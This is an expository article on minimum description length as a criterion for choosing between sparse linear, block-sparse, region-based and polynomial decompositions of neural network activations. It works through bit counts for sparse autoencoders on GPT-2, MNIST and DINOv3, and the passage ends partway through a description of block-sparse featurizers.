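# Description length as a criterion for choosing between linear and structured decompositions of neural network activations

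## What is being described, and how bits are counted

Interpretability researchers try to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. They usually study its activations. An activation is the vector x of d numbers that the network computes at one layer for one position in its input. A position is a token (a word or piece of a word) in a language model, and a small patch of the picture in an image model. In the small version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, d is 768. A single one of these numbers rarely means anything by itself, so researchers look for a decomposition, a rule that writes every activation as a combination of reusable parts plus an error. They disagree about what kind of part to look for. One proposal is to count the bits needed to describe the activations with each kind of part, and to prefer the kind that needs the fewest.

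### One concept on a circle

The days of the week are the standard example. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found the seven days arranged in calendar order around a circle in the activations of GPT-2 and of Mistral 7B, a larger open model. A circle lies in a plane, so representing it takes two directions in the space of activations. When the model processes "Monday", its activation contains a point on that circle, added to whatever else the network represents at that position in the text.

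We can describe the weekday part of such an activation with two coordinates in the plane, with an angle, or by storing seven directions and naming the one that applies. Engels and colleagues concluded that the circle respects a continuous notion of time, which would favour an angle. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and found something closer to seven discrete states. Adding a clock time to the sentence moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Pushing the activation along the ring had almost no effect on the hour the model then predicted. On that evidence, a name from a list of seven captures nearly everything of interest, and most of the precision in an angle given to several decimal places is unnecessary.

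### Four forms of decomposition

The most widely used form of decomposition gives each concept a single direction. Ramírez and Sapiro (2011) define its terms for signals in general in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*. The stored set of parts is the dictionary, each part is an atom, and the list of atoms active for one signal is the support. The model is sparse if the support is short compared with the dictionary and the error is still small.

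The usual tool for activations is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a trained network made of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix and sets negative results to zero, which leaves one strength per atom. The decoder scales each atom by its strength and adds up the results. Training reduces both the squared error of this sum and a penalty that keeps most strengths at zero. An SAE can represent the weekday circle, but awkwardly. Engels and colleagues argue that the penalty discourages using the same two atoms for every weekday token, so the dictionary tends to contain many atoms that lie in the same plane. They found the circle by grouping such atoms.

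Three other forms are alternatives to the sum of directions. In the table, e is the error, and the last column lists what a sender would have to transmit to a receiver who already has the stored parts.

| Form | How it writes an activation | What the receiver needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse sum of directions | x = Σ zᵢwᵢ + e, over the few active atoms | Which atoms are active, and the strength zᵢ of each |
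| Sparse sum of blocks or manifolds | x = Σ zᵢDᵢ + e, over the few active blocks | Which blocks are active, and the position zᵢ inside each |
| Mixture of local regions | x = μⱼ + Wⱼz + e, for one region j | Which one region applies, and the offset z from its centre μⱼ |
| Polynomial function | xxᵀ = Σ zᵢWᵢ + e, where zᵢ = xᵀWᵢx | Which quadratic functions are active, their values, and the sign of x |

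The second row comes from *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), which sorts the directions into G blocks of b directions each and allows only k blocks to be active for any one activation. Inside an active block, all b coordinates vary freely. The weekday plane would then be one block with b = 2, whose coordinates give the day. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a whole colour circle can activate as one atom.

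In this literature, a manifold is a low-dimensional and possibly curved set of points on which the values of one concept lie. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) defines a general model in which an activation is the sum of one point from each of a few active manifolds. If every manifold is a ray from the origin, the model reduces to a sum of directions, so the first row of the table is a special case of the second. The block form is a flat approximation to the general model because a block stores the plane that contains the circle but not the circle itself. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that they use the word "manifold" partly by convention and partly in the hope that it applies, since nobody has shown that real activations meet the strict mathematical definition.

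Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide the space of activations into as many as 32,000 regions, each with a centre and, in their experiments, ten directions of local variation. Unlike the first two forms, this one makes its components mutually exclusive, because the model draws each activation from exactly one region. In practice the method assigns an activation to several regions with weights that sum to one, but, as Fel and colleagues point out, those weights represent uncertainty about which region the activation came from, not the presence of several concepts at once.

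*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) uses the least familiar form, the polynomial. Each part is a quadratic function, a weighted sum of products of pairs of entries of x. The simplest is a squared projection, (wᵀx)², which measures how far x extends along w in either direction. Sums and differences of such squares can pick out ellipsoids and other curved regions, which no sum of ordinary directions can do. However, the method reconstructs the table of all pairwise products, xxᵀ, instead of x. Since x and −x produce the same table, a receiver needs one more bit, for the sign, to recover x.

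### The two-part code

Counting bits to choose between explanations is an old idea in statistics. The survey *The Minimum Description Length Principle for Pattern Mining* (2020) dates the minimum description length (MDL) principle to a 1978 paper by Jorma Rissanen and cites Peter Grünwald's 2007 textbook as the major reference. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) covers work since the textbook.

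The principle relies on the fact that any regularity in data makes a shorter description possible. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* illustrates this with three strings of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats 0001 throughout, so a one-line program can print it. The second records tosses of a fair coin, and any code fixed before the tosses has less than a one-in-a-million chance of saving more than 20 bits. The third has about four 0s for every 1 and no other pattern, and it can be compressed to roughly 7,200 bits.

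In its earliest form, which is also the form that matters most here, MDL uses a two-part code. The sender first transmits a model H and then the data D, encoded with the model's help. The best model is the one that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H),

where L is a length in bits. Grünwald's example is fitting a curve to scattered points. A straight line takes few bits to state but leaves large errors to transmit. A polynomial of high enough degree passes through every point and leaves no errors, but its coefficients are as numerous as the points. The total is smallest somewhere in between, and so the method guards against overfitting without a separate rule for it.

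For activations, the model is the dictionary, and the data part is everything else the receiver needs to reconstruct each activation. Ramírez and Sapiro used such codes to choose the dictionary size and the length of the support, which engineers had previously tuned by hand. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) applied the approach to SAEs in *Interpretability as Compression*. They imagine sending a network's activations to a friend by sending the strengths of the atoms and the decoder that turns those strengths back into activations.

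L(H) is the difficult term because, as Grünwald warns, the same hypothesis can have a long description under one code and a short one under another, which could make the whole procedure arbitrary. In principle one could use the Kolmogorov complexity of the data, which is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. Changing the programming language alters that length by at most a constant. But no algorithm can compute it in general, and for small samples the constant can decide the outcome. Later versions of MDL remove much of the arbitrariness for well-behaved families of models with a fixed number of parameters. Most of the bit counts that interpretability researchers have published for dictionaries use the older, two-part version, so Grünwald's warning applies to them.

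### Entropy, or the average length of a code

Description lengths are calculated from probabilities, without sending an actual message. The ideal code uses −log₂ P bits for an outcome of probability P. If the seven days of the week are equally common, naming one takes log₂ 7, or about 2.81, bits. The average of these lengths over all outcomes, weighted by probability, is the entropy. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites Claude Shannon's 1948 result that no code has an average length below the entropy.

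Take an atom that is on for 10% of activations. Reporting "on" costs −log₂ 0.1 = 3.32 bits and reporting "off" costs −log₂ 0.9 = 0.152 bits. The average is

0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.152 = 0.469 bits.

The sender can average less than one bit per activation by encoding a long run of activations together. A record of the atom's state over 1,000 activations takes about 469 bits instead of 1,000. An atom that is on only 1% of the time takes 0.081 bits per activation, so a dictionary with thousands of atoms can still give short messages if most of them stay off.

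These figures assume that the sender and the receiver have the frequencies right. If their code assumes an atom is on 1% of the time, but it is actually on 10% of the time, the code uses an average of 0.677 bits instead of the 0.469 it would use with the correct frequency. A bit count therefore depends on the assumed probabilities as well as the decomposition, and a poor choice of probabilities can give a good decomposition a high bit count.

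### Why real numbers need a tolerance

Whether an atom is on or off is easy to encode. Its strength is harder, because it is a real number from a continuous range and would take infinitely many digits to describe exactly. The sender and receiver therefore have to agree on a distortion δ, the squared error that the description may leave.

For a quantity whose values follow a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, information theory gives the smallest possible average cost:

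½ log₂(variance / δ) bits.

With a variance of 1 and a tolerated squared error δ of 0.2, this is ½ log₂ 5, or 1.16 bits. Tightening δ to 0.05 raises it to 2.16 bits, and each further fourfold tightening adds another bit. If the variance is no larger than δ, no bits are needed, because the receiver can assume the average value and be close enough. Fel and colleagues use a smoothed version, ½ log₂(1 + variance/δ), so that their totals have no sharp bend where a variance drops below δ. This version gives 1.29 bits in the first example.

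Real strengths and positions may not follow a Gaussian distribution. But a Gaussian takes more bits to describe than any other distribution with the same variance, so the formula still gives an upper bound. This bound can be far too high, as it may be for a concept that takes only seven values.

### The four costs

Almost every bit count for activations is the sum of the same four items, though researchers differ in how they calculate the bits for each item and sometimes leave one out.

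The description starts with the support, which is the set of active atoms, blocks or regions. There are two common ways to count its bits. If each of 100 atoms is on 10% of the time, independently of the others, the entropy is 100 × 0.469, or 46.9 bits. If exactly ten of the 100 are on each time, there are about 17 trillion possible sets, and naming one takes 44.0 bits. The second figure is slightly lower because the number of active atoms is known in advance.

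The next part of the description contains the strengths of the active atoms, or the positions inside the active blocks or regions. The Gaussian rate is one way to count the bits for each of these numbers. A block with b directions needs b numbers every time it is active.

The third item is the residual, the part of the activation that the dictionary does not capture. Fel and colleagues count bits for whatever portion of it exceeds the tolerance, which makes crude and precise decompositions comparable. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare only SAEs whose error is within the tolerance, so the residual adds no bits.

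The last item to count is the dictionary. The sender transmits it once, so the number of bits it adds per activation depends on N, the number of activations described. A dictionary of 25,000 atoms, each with 768 numbers at 8 bits per number, takes about 154 million bits. That is 154 bits per activation if N is a million and 0.15 if N is a billion. With enough data, the dictionary adds almost nothing per activation, so a criterion meant to penalize elaborate models penalizes the size of the dictionary much less.

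Lowering one of the four bit counts tends to raise another. A wider dictionary usually leaves a smaller residual or needs fewer active atoms, but each atom then takes more bits to identify. Reconstruction error alone does not measure this trade-off. When Fel and colleagues trained block dictionaries on DINOv3, an image model from Meta, the error fell every time they allowed more blocks, larger blocks or more active blocks, so minimising error always favoured the bigger dictionary.

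A total in bits can rank the candidate decompositions. But if two of them reconstruct the activations equally well, it is less clear whether the one that takes fewer bits is also the right description of the network, or one that a person can understand. Grünwald treats the preference for short descriptions as a strategy for learning from limited data, and denies that it implies a belief that simple models are more likely to be true. Ayonrinde and colleagues hold that a short explanation of activations is useful to people only if they can also understand its parts one at a time, which is a separate requirement.

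## The case for the shortest sparse linear code

Researchers train SAEs to keep few atoms active because they want parts that a person can understand. Human ratings are slow to collect and cannot be used to steer training, so researchers use the number of active atoms (L0) as a substitute. Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that this works because a sparse code is usually a short one, and that when the sparsest code is not the shortest, the shorter code is better. On this view, researchers should choose the dictionary size and the number of active atoms that make the code shortest.

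The usual training objective is already close to a bit count. Suppose the errors follow a Gaussian distribution and the strengths an exponential one, in which small values are common and large ones rare. The ideal code length for an error is then a constant plus a multiple of its square, and for a strength it is a constant plus a multiple of the strength. Apart from the constants, the sum is the squared error plus a penalty on the total strength, which is what many SAEs minimise. Leaving out the constants makes no difference while the dictionary size is fixed. But each atom adds a constant, so an objective without them cannot be used to choose the number of atoms.

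There is some theoretical reason to expect a sparse code to find the right parts. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) assumes that hidden causes generate the data, that only a few of them are active at a time, and that neurons cannot have negative activity. It proves that, under these assumptions, the statistically optimal code gives each cause its own neuron. If there are too few neurons, the optimal code spreads the causes over many of them, in a way that a sparse decomposition can still undo. The proof does not establish that a real network's activations arise this way.

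### Choosing the size of an image dictionary

Ramírez and Sapiro worked out the full bit count for photographs cut into patches of 8 by 8 pixels. Their total has terms for the error, the strengths and the dictionary. To encode which k of the p atoms are active, they first send k, which takes log₂ p bits, and then identify the set among all possible sets of k atoms. The strength of each active atom also needs one bit for its sign and more for its size.

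The dictionary's precision follows a standard result about two-part codes, that a model should be encoded more precisely when there is more data to fit it. With N patches, the dictionary's numbers are rounded to steps of 1/√N, so each number takes roughly ½ log₂ N bits, or about 10 bits for a million patches. Adding an atom shortens the total message only if it saves more bits elsewhere than it takes to encode.

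The search for the best dictionary size either adds atoms to an empty dictionary or removes the least used atoms from a large one, and stops when the total description length no longer falls. Ramírez and Sapiro started with 256 atoms and a large collection of photographs, and ended with 250 atoms and 4.1 bits per pixel, compared with 8 in the original files.

The results for a single photograph of boats are less clear. Removing atoms from the 250-atom dictionary left 170, at 5.13 bits per pixel. Adding atoms one at a time stopped at 34, at 5.19 bits, and a faster version of the same search stopped at 20, at 5.22. The largest dictionary has more than eight times as many atoms as the smallest, but the code lengths differ by less than 2%, so they are little help in determining the true number of parts in the photograph.

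Ramírez and Sapiro treat the probabilities in their code as a modelling tool, not as a claim about the nature of the data, and they judge the dictionaries by how well they remove noise from pictures. They made a somewhat stronger claim in an earlier, shorter paper, *Sparse Coding and Dictionary Learning Based on the MDL Principle* (2010), where they took the match between the dictionary's final size and the intuitive complexity of the data as validation of the method. They also used code length as a classifier by training one dictionary per texture and assigning each patch of a mosaic to the texture whose dictionary gave the shortest description. This mislabelled 7.5% of the mosaic.

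### Features as the simplest factorization

Interpretability researchers have applied the same idea to a more ambitious goal, defining the word "feature". They use it for whatever a network represents as a unit, but they have no agreed definition. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Trenton Bricken, Joshua Batson and colleagues proposed defining features as the parts in the simplest factorization of the activations. This definition would also solve the problem of choosing the number of atoms in dictionary learning. Researchers must set that number beforehand, and it is hard to know whether a given number captures every feature without splitting some of them into pieces.

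The note writes the activations as A = SD, where the matrix S holds the strengths and D is the dictionary. To measure simplicity, the researchers sorted the entries of each matrix into a histogram with 100 bins, treated the histogram as a probability distribution, and added up −log₂ P over all the entries to get what they call the total information. Sparse codes tend to have a low total because common values take few bits. If 95% of the entries in S are zero, each zero takes only 0.07 bits. Adding atoms adds entries to D but may also allow a sparser S, so the total can rise or fall.

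They tested the measure on artificial data whose true factors they knew. They generated sparse vectors, projected them at random into 32 dimensions, and ran dictionary learning with many dictionary sizes and sparsity penalties. Then they plotted each solution's reconstruction error against its total information. The curve "bounced" where the dictionary size matched the true number of factors. No other solution had both a smaller error and less information than the solutions with the correct number of factors, which also matched the true factors most closely.

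The researchers suggest that such a bounce in real data would be significant evidence that there are real features to find. They asked readers to treat these results like a colleague's preliminary results at a lab meeting, which seems right because the synthetic data had exactly the structure that the method looks for. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *SynthSAEBench* that synthetic tests of SAEs are commonly too small and unrealistic to mean much. Their synthetic data include features that are correlated or arranged in hierarchies. On these data, as in language models, an SAE that reconstructs well has not necessarily found the right features.

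### An SAE as a message

Ayonrinde and colleagues applied the idea to SAEs in 2024. Anyone given the feature strengths and the decoder must be able to rebuild the activations to within a tolerance ε. The tolerance can limit either the squared error or how much worse the network's predictions become when it runs on the rebuilt activations. An SAE is ε-MDL-optimal if no other SAE within the tolerance has a shorter description.

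To find the shortest sparse linear code, researchers first fix an error tolerance ε and train SAEs of different widths and sparsities that all meet it. They then round the atoms' strengths more and more coarsely until the extra error becomes noticeable, which shows how much precision the receiver needs. They compute the entropy of each atom's rounded strength, zeros included, and add up the entropies. The SAE with the smallest sum gives the shortest code.

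This count leaves out the residual. It also leaves out the dictionary, whose share of each message Ayonrinde and colleagues treat as negligible. Ramírez and Sapiro's total included both terms, and omitting them matters.

The procedure also requires training many SAEs to select one. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest putting the entropy into the training objective instead. In related work on dictionary learning for images, *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) adds a penalty to the usual objective for each atom used at least once, and interprets the resulting three terms as the code lengths of the residual, the strengths and the atoms. In *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (2025), a penalty of this kind gave better reconstructions of CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs,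 with fewer atoms than the usual sparsity penalty did.

### Parts that can be understood separately

A general-purpose compressor might well produce a shorter message that nobody could read. Ayonrinde and colleagues exclude such codes by requiring that people can understand the parts one at a time. Under this requirement, which they call independent additivity, the explanation of several active atoms together should be the sum of their individual explanations. In their example, "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" add up to a big blue bouncy ball. If an atom's meaning depended on which others were active, a reader would have to consider pairs and larger combinations, and a dictionary of 25,000 atoms has over 300 million pairs.

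A linear decoder meets the requirement, unlike most nonlinear ones, because each atom adds its own vector to the output regardless of the others. The requirement also means that the description length has to be the sum of the entropies of the individual atoms, so the sender cannot save bits by exploiting which atoms tend to appear together. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow an exception for atoms arranged in trees, where a child atom such as "bird" can be active only if its parent "animal" is.

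Engineers who split a language model between two machines also need to send activations in few bits, but they don't need to understand them. *Understanding Rate-Distortion Performance in Distributed Transformer Inference* (2026) reports a learned code for GPT-2 activations that used 150 bits per token, against 12,288 without compression, while the model predicted text equally well. That is roughly a tenth of what an SAE needs, as the next calculation shows. The comparison is not fair, because the experiments included a penalty on bits during training, which probably made the activations easier to compress. Still, it suggests that a researcher who used description length as the only criterion would not choose an SAE.

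### The numbers for GPT-2

For a quick estimate, Ayonrinde and colleagues use an upper bound on the description length of one activation:

L0 × (B + log₂ D).

Here D is the number of atoms and B is the number of bits for each strength. Each active atom takes log₂ D bits to identify and B bits to record its strength. *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) uses the same formula to calculate the bandwidth AI agents would need to exchange SAE codes. With 4,096 atoms and 16-bit strengths, each active atom takes 12 + 16 = 28 bits.

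Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the bound to a publicly available SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2. The SAE has 25,000 atoms, of which 65 are active on average. Each active atom takes 7 bits for its strength and 14.6 bits to identify it, so the code takes 65 × (7 + 14.6), or about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 numbers of the raw activation at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits. They acknowledge that the two figures are not strictly comparable, because the SAE captures only 93% of the variance in the activations.

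Under the bound, doubling the dictionary adds one bit to every index. For this SAE, the wider dictionary is worth having if it lowers the average number of active atoms from 65 to 62 or fewer at the same error. A researcher who looked only at L0 would accept any reduction and keep widening the dictionary until a single atom represented each activation.

Ayonrinde and colleagues want to show that description length rules out this extreme. They imagine a dictionary with an entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so naming one of the 50,257¹²⁸ possible texts takes 128 × log₂ 50,257, or 1,999 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues report a description length of 13,993 bits, which is 1,999 multiplied by 7, the number of bits for the strength. But their own formula adds these two numbers, which gives 2,006 bits. A reader pointed out the discrepancy in a comment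 on the forum version. The researchers confirmed that they had multiplied by 7, and noted that even 1,999 bits is more than 1,405.

That reply is correct, but the argument still fails, because memorising requires an entry only for each activation actually collected, not for each of some 10⁶⁰² possible texts. If there are a billion activations, naming one takes log₂ 10⁹, or about 30 bits, and no strength is needed because the stored vector already has the right length. By the same reasoning that gives the bound, the SAE's description is almost 50 times as long as the memorised one.

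Memorising takes many bits because of the dictionary. Each stored activation is an atom of 768 numbers, or 5,376 bits, and the sender uses it only once. The full message therefore takes about 5,406 bits per activation, slightly more than sending the raw numbers.

| Way of sending one GPT-2 activation | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, by the bound | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 |
| Same SAE, with Ramírez and Sapiro's code for the support | 65 × 7 + 662 | 1,117 |
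| Raw activation | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| An atom for every possible text, as published | 7 × 1,999 | 13,993 |
| An atom for every possible text, by the bound | 7 + 1,999 | 2,006 |
| A billion memorised activations, dictionary ignored | log₂ 10⁹ | 30 |
| A billion memorised activations, dictionary included | 30 + 5,376 | 5,406 |

The argument for ignoring the dictionary depends on its size staying fixed as the data grow. That is reasonable for 25,000 atoms and a billion activations, but it fails when the dictionary grows along with the data. With a billion activations, a dictionary of 12 million atoms would add about 65 bits to the description of each activation, as much as one extra index bit for each of its 65 active atoms. Comparisons between dictionaries of that size or larger should include the dictionary's bits in the description length.

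The second row of the table also shows how much the description length depends on the choice of code. The bound includes bits for the order in which the sender lists the atoms, though the receiver doesn't need it. Encoding the 65 atoms as an unordered set saves nearly 300 bits, a fifth of the total, with no change to the SAE.

### Strokes in handwritten digits

The main experiment in *Interpretability as Compression* uses SAEs to describe images from MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, rather than a network's activations. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs of many widths to the same mean squared error of 0.015, measured on images not used in training. Rounding each nonzero strength to about 5 bits changed that error by about 0.0001.

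The description was long when the dictionary was either narrow or very wide. In narrow dictionaries, many atoms were active at once, and most of the bits encoded their strengths. These atoms looked like small fragments of digits or blurry patterns covering the whole image. In very wide dictionaries, few atoms were active, but identifying them took many bits, and the atoms looked like complete digits from the dataset. The description was shortest at an intermediate width, where the atoms looked like pen strokes that could belong to several digits.

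Testing on new images partly makes up for the missing dictionary term. A dictionary of memorised digits will reconstruct a new digit accurately only if it contains a similar one. The widest SAEs did begin to overfit, and Ayonrinde and colleagues had to stop their training early. They also caution that the criterion cannot always exclude near-memorised solutions, and that whether it can depends on the tolerance and the dataset.

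They describe the minimum as a bounce like the one in Anthropic's note, but in real rather than synthetic data. It is weaker evidence than the minimum in the synthetic experiment, which fell at a number the researchers already knew to be correct. MNIST has no known number of strokes, so the only check is whether the atoms look sensible to a person. A minimum can also appear when the data have no true number of parts. As the dictionary widens, the number of active atoms falls and the bits per atom rise, so their product will often be smallest somewhere in the middle.

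### When a combination deserves its own atom

Larger dictionaries tend to divide concepts more finely, which researchers call feature splitting. Splitting an atom for mathematical terminology into separate ones for quantifiers and category theory is useful, but one small model's dictionary had dozens of atoms for the letter P in different contexts, which is not. Description length offers a rule for distinguishing useful splits from useless ones. Ayonrinde and colleagues illustrate it with two concepts, A and B, each either present or absent.

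A dictionary can store one atom for concept A and one for concept B, and use both when both concepts are present. Or it can add a third atom for "A and B" and use the first two only when one concept is present without the other. The reconstructions are identical, but the third atom always lowers L0 because one active atom replaces two when A and B occur together. A researcher who minimised L0 would therefore add it every time.

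Suppose A and B are each present 10% of the time. With two atoms, the description takes 2 × 0.469, or 0.938 bits. The cost with three atoms depends on how often the concepts occur together:

| A and B occur together | L0 with two atoms | L0 with three | Bits with two atoms | Bits with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 5% of the time | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.938 | 0.859 |

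If the concepts are independent, adding the third atom makes the message longer, so it should be left out. If they occur together 5% of the time, adding it makes the message shorter. The break-even point is about 2.5%.

The reason is that the sender must encode each atom separately. If the two concepts are independent, the entropy of the pair is 0.938 bits, and no code can do better on average. If they are correlated and occur together 5% of the time, the entropy drops to 0.848 bits, but two separately encoded atoms still take 0.938. The sender may not exploit the correlation directly, so only a third atom can save most of the difference. The criterion therefore favours splitting when it adds an atom for a combination that is common enough.

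That is a problem if the aim is to find one atom per concept. In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) start from Ayonrinde and colleagues' picture of the SAE as a message, but count active atoms instead of bits and study SAEs with fewer atoms than there are concepts. Their smallest case has three concepts and two atoms, both of which may be active at once. Replacing an atom for concept j with one for "i and j" reduces the error if the two concepts occur together more often than j occurs without i. They also prove in general that requiring one concept per atom can never improve the best available trade-off between error and sparsity, and often makes it worse.

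The proofs about co-occurrence assume that concepts are perfectly perpendicular and either fully on or fully off, so the exact inequalities will not hold for real SAEs. The problem remains without these assumptions, because whether a combination gets an atom depends on how often its members occur together in the text. The shortest code would combine two frequently paired concepts even if the network handled them by entirely separate mechanisms.

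### Evidence from language models

The experiments so far all use dictionaries of single directions. They compare wide dictionaries with narrow ones and sparse codes with denser ones, and they support the claim that description length can locate a sensible compromise. They do not show that a sum of directions gives a shorter description than a sum of blocks, because none of them tested blocks. Ayonrinde and colleagues mentioned groups of directions that switch on together as a promising design, and Fel and colleagues later used a bit count to compare directions with blocks.

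Even among ordinary SAEs, the evidence from language models is thin. A direct test would be to train SAEs of many widths on one model, hold the error fixed, and look for a minimum in the number of bits. The GPT-2 figures are not such a test, since they describe one SAE and two hypothetical alternatives. The closest test seems to be *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), which looked for the correct L0 at a fixed width.

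They object that the MDL procedure cannot choose L0 for a dictionary of a given width, because it compares only SAEs with nearly the same error. At a fixed width, more active atoms mean a smaller error, so the error tolerance determines L0 before description lengths are compared. The objection applies to Ayonrinde and colleagues' version of the criterion but not to Ramírez and Sapiro's, which counts the bits needed to encode the residual and so adds an active atom whenever the atom takes fewer bits than it saves on the residual.

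Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also show what happens when L0 is too low. They built artificial activations from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE trained with L0 = 11 recovered the features exactly. One trained with L0 = 5 learned atoms that mixed correlated features. These mixtures reconstructed the data with a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true features under the same limit. The two dictionaries have the same width and number of active atoms, so the bound gives them equal description lengths. The mixed dictionary also takes less than half as many bits as the correct SAE with L0 = 11. Choosing the shortest code would therefore lead to the right features only if the error tolerance were below 2.73.

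Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained SAEs with 32,768 atoms on two small language models, Google's Gemma-2-2b and Meta's Llama-3.2-1b. The true features of these models are unknown, so they judged L0 indirectly, by how much the atoms overlap in direction and how well a few atoms can predict labelled properties of the text in more than 100 tasks. Both measures pointed to an L0 of around 200, although for one layer of Gemma the overlap was almost flat over a wide range of L0. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100. With 7 bits per strength, the bound gives 4,400 bits for an L0 of 200 and 2,200 for an L0 of 100. The extra 2,200 bits are justified only if they save at least as many bits in describing the error, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not measure that saving.

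Some evidence also suggests that real activations have no correct number of atoms. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compares SAEs of different sizes trained on the same language model. Some atoms in the larger SAEs were new, and others resembled atoms in the smaller ones. A second SAE, trained on the atoms of the first, could split them into parts that were also interpretable. The paper concludes that larger SAEs are unlikely to find one set of units suitable for every purpose, and that the choice of dictionary size is subjective. A clear bounce in the description length of a language model's activations would be good evidence against this.

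## The case for blocks of directions

Fel and colleagues compared the number of bits needed to describe DINOv3's activations with single directions and with blocks of directions, and found that blocks of two to four directions needed the fewest. They regard every decomposition method as a hypothesis about how the activations arise, and they adopt the sum-of-manifolds model of Bhalla and colleagues as theirs.

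If that is right, a decomposition has to recover which concepts are present and where each one lies on its manifold. Fel and colleagues argue that only the presence of concepts should be sparse. An SAE doesn't make this distinction, because every extra coordinate it uses to locate a point on a manifold counts as another active atom.

### Deriving the block penalty

Suppose that each concept i occupies a flat subspace of b dimensions, and let Dᵢ be a set of b perpendicular unit vectors that span it. An activation is then

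x = Σ zᵢDᵢ + ε,

where zᵢ holds the b coordinates of concept i and ε is Gaussian noise with variance σ² in every direction. Fel and colleagues assume that each concept is absent with probability 1 − π. When it is present, its coordinates are equally likely to be anywhere in a ball of radius R. Statisticians call this a spike-and-slab prior, because it combines a spike of probability at zero with a flat slab elsewhere.

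To find the most probable coordinates for a given activation and a fixed dictionary, we add up negative log probabilities. The noise contributes the squared error divided by 2σ². Each absent concept contributes −log(1 − π), and each present one contributes −log π + log V, where V is the volume of the ball. Switching a block on therefore adds log[(1 − π)V/π], wherever in the ball the point lies. Multiplying everything by σ² gives the quantity to minimise:

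½‖x − zD‖² + λ × (number of active blocks), with λ = σ² log[(1 − π)V/π].

The penalty depends on the number of active blocks and not on how many coordinates are nonzero inside them, because rotating a block's b vectors within their subspace changes all the coordinates without changing the subspace or the activation.

We can also express this penalty in bits. Suppose a concept is present 1% of the time, the radius is 10, and the sender rounds positions to steps of one unit. A three-dimensional ball of that radius contains about 4,189 cells, so specifying one takes 12.0 bits. Reporting "on" instead of "off" takes another log₂ 99, or 6.6 bits, for a total of 18.7. Three separate directions with the same range and frequency would take 11.0 bits each, or 32.9 together. Nearly all of the difference arises because the sender reports presence once for the block but three times for the separate directions.

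The rounding step matters more than is apparent from the formula, because λ depends on the unit of measurement. The proof compares the probability that a block is absent with the probability density of its being at a point, and that density changes with the unit. Fel and colleagues note that V grows as Rᵇ, so a larger block must reduce the error more to be worth switching on, but this holds only if the radius is more than about one unit. A bit count avoids the problem by stating the precision explicitly.

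The result also assumes that the dictionary is given. It identifies the best coordinates once the right subspaces are known, but it does not show that training will find those subspaces or that a real network has such subspaces.

### What happens when single directions have to do the job

Fel and colleagues explain tiling as the best that a sparse code of single directions can do with a curved concept. On a tight budget of active atoms, it is cheaper to cover a stretch of the manifold with one atom than to use all b coordinates everywhere. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a bound on how many atoms this takes. Let a concept of strength t fill a patch of a b-dimensional subspace, and let at most m atoms fire for it, with m less than b. To keep the error below ε everywhere, the dictionary needs at least a constant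 times

(t/ε)^((b − m)/m)

atoms. If one atom may fire for a two-dimensional concept, halving the error doubles this minimum. For a three-dimensional concept, it quadruples the minimum. Once b atoms may fire together, b atoms are enough for any accuracy.

However, an SAE may still add atoms when it can use b of them at once. Dalili and Mahdavi show that adding atoms can lower the usual penalty on total strength. For example, a point at distance 1 from the origin, halfway between two perpendicular atoms, requires a strength of 0.71 from each, for a total of 1.41. A single atom pointing straight at the point would need a strength of only 1. Adding that atom therefore lowers the penalty, even though the original pair already reconstructs the point exactly. The proof covers SAEs with this type of penalty, but not those that keep only the k strongest atoms.

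### Three ways to build a block dictionary

Finding the best set of blocks exactly is intractable in general, so Fel and colleagues propose three approximate methods, called block-sparse featurizers. All three use a linear decoder and allow negative coordinates. Most SAEs set negative values to zero, which would confine a two-dimensional block to a quarter of its plane and cut off most of the weekday circle.

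The Vanilla version is the closest to an ordinary SAE. Its encoder and decoder are separate matrices, and it keeps the k blocks with the longest coordinate vectors. With b = 1, it becomes an SAE that keeps the k strongest atoms, except that their strengths can be positive or negative.

The Grassmannian version also keeps the k longest blocks, but it forces the directions within each block to be perpendicular and uses the transpose of the decoder as its encoder. One learned number, shared by all blocks, corrects the overall scale. The directions drift from perpendicular during training, so the method makes them perpendicular again every 20 steps.

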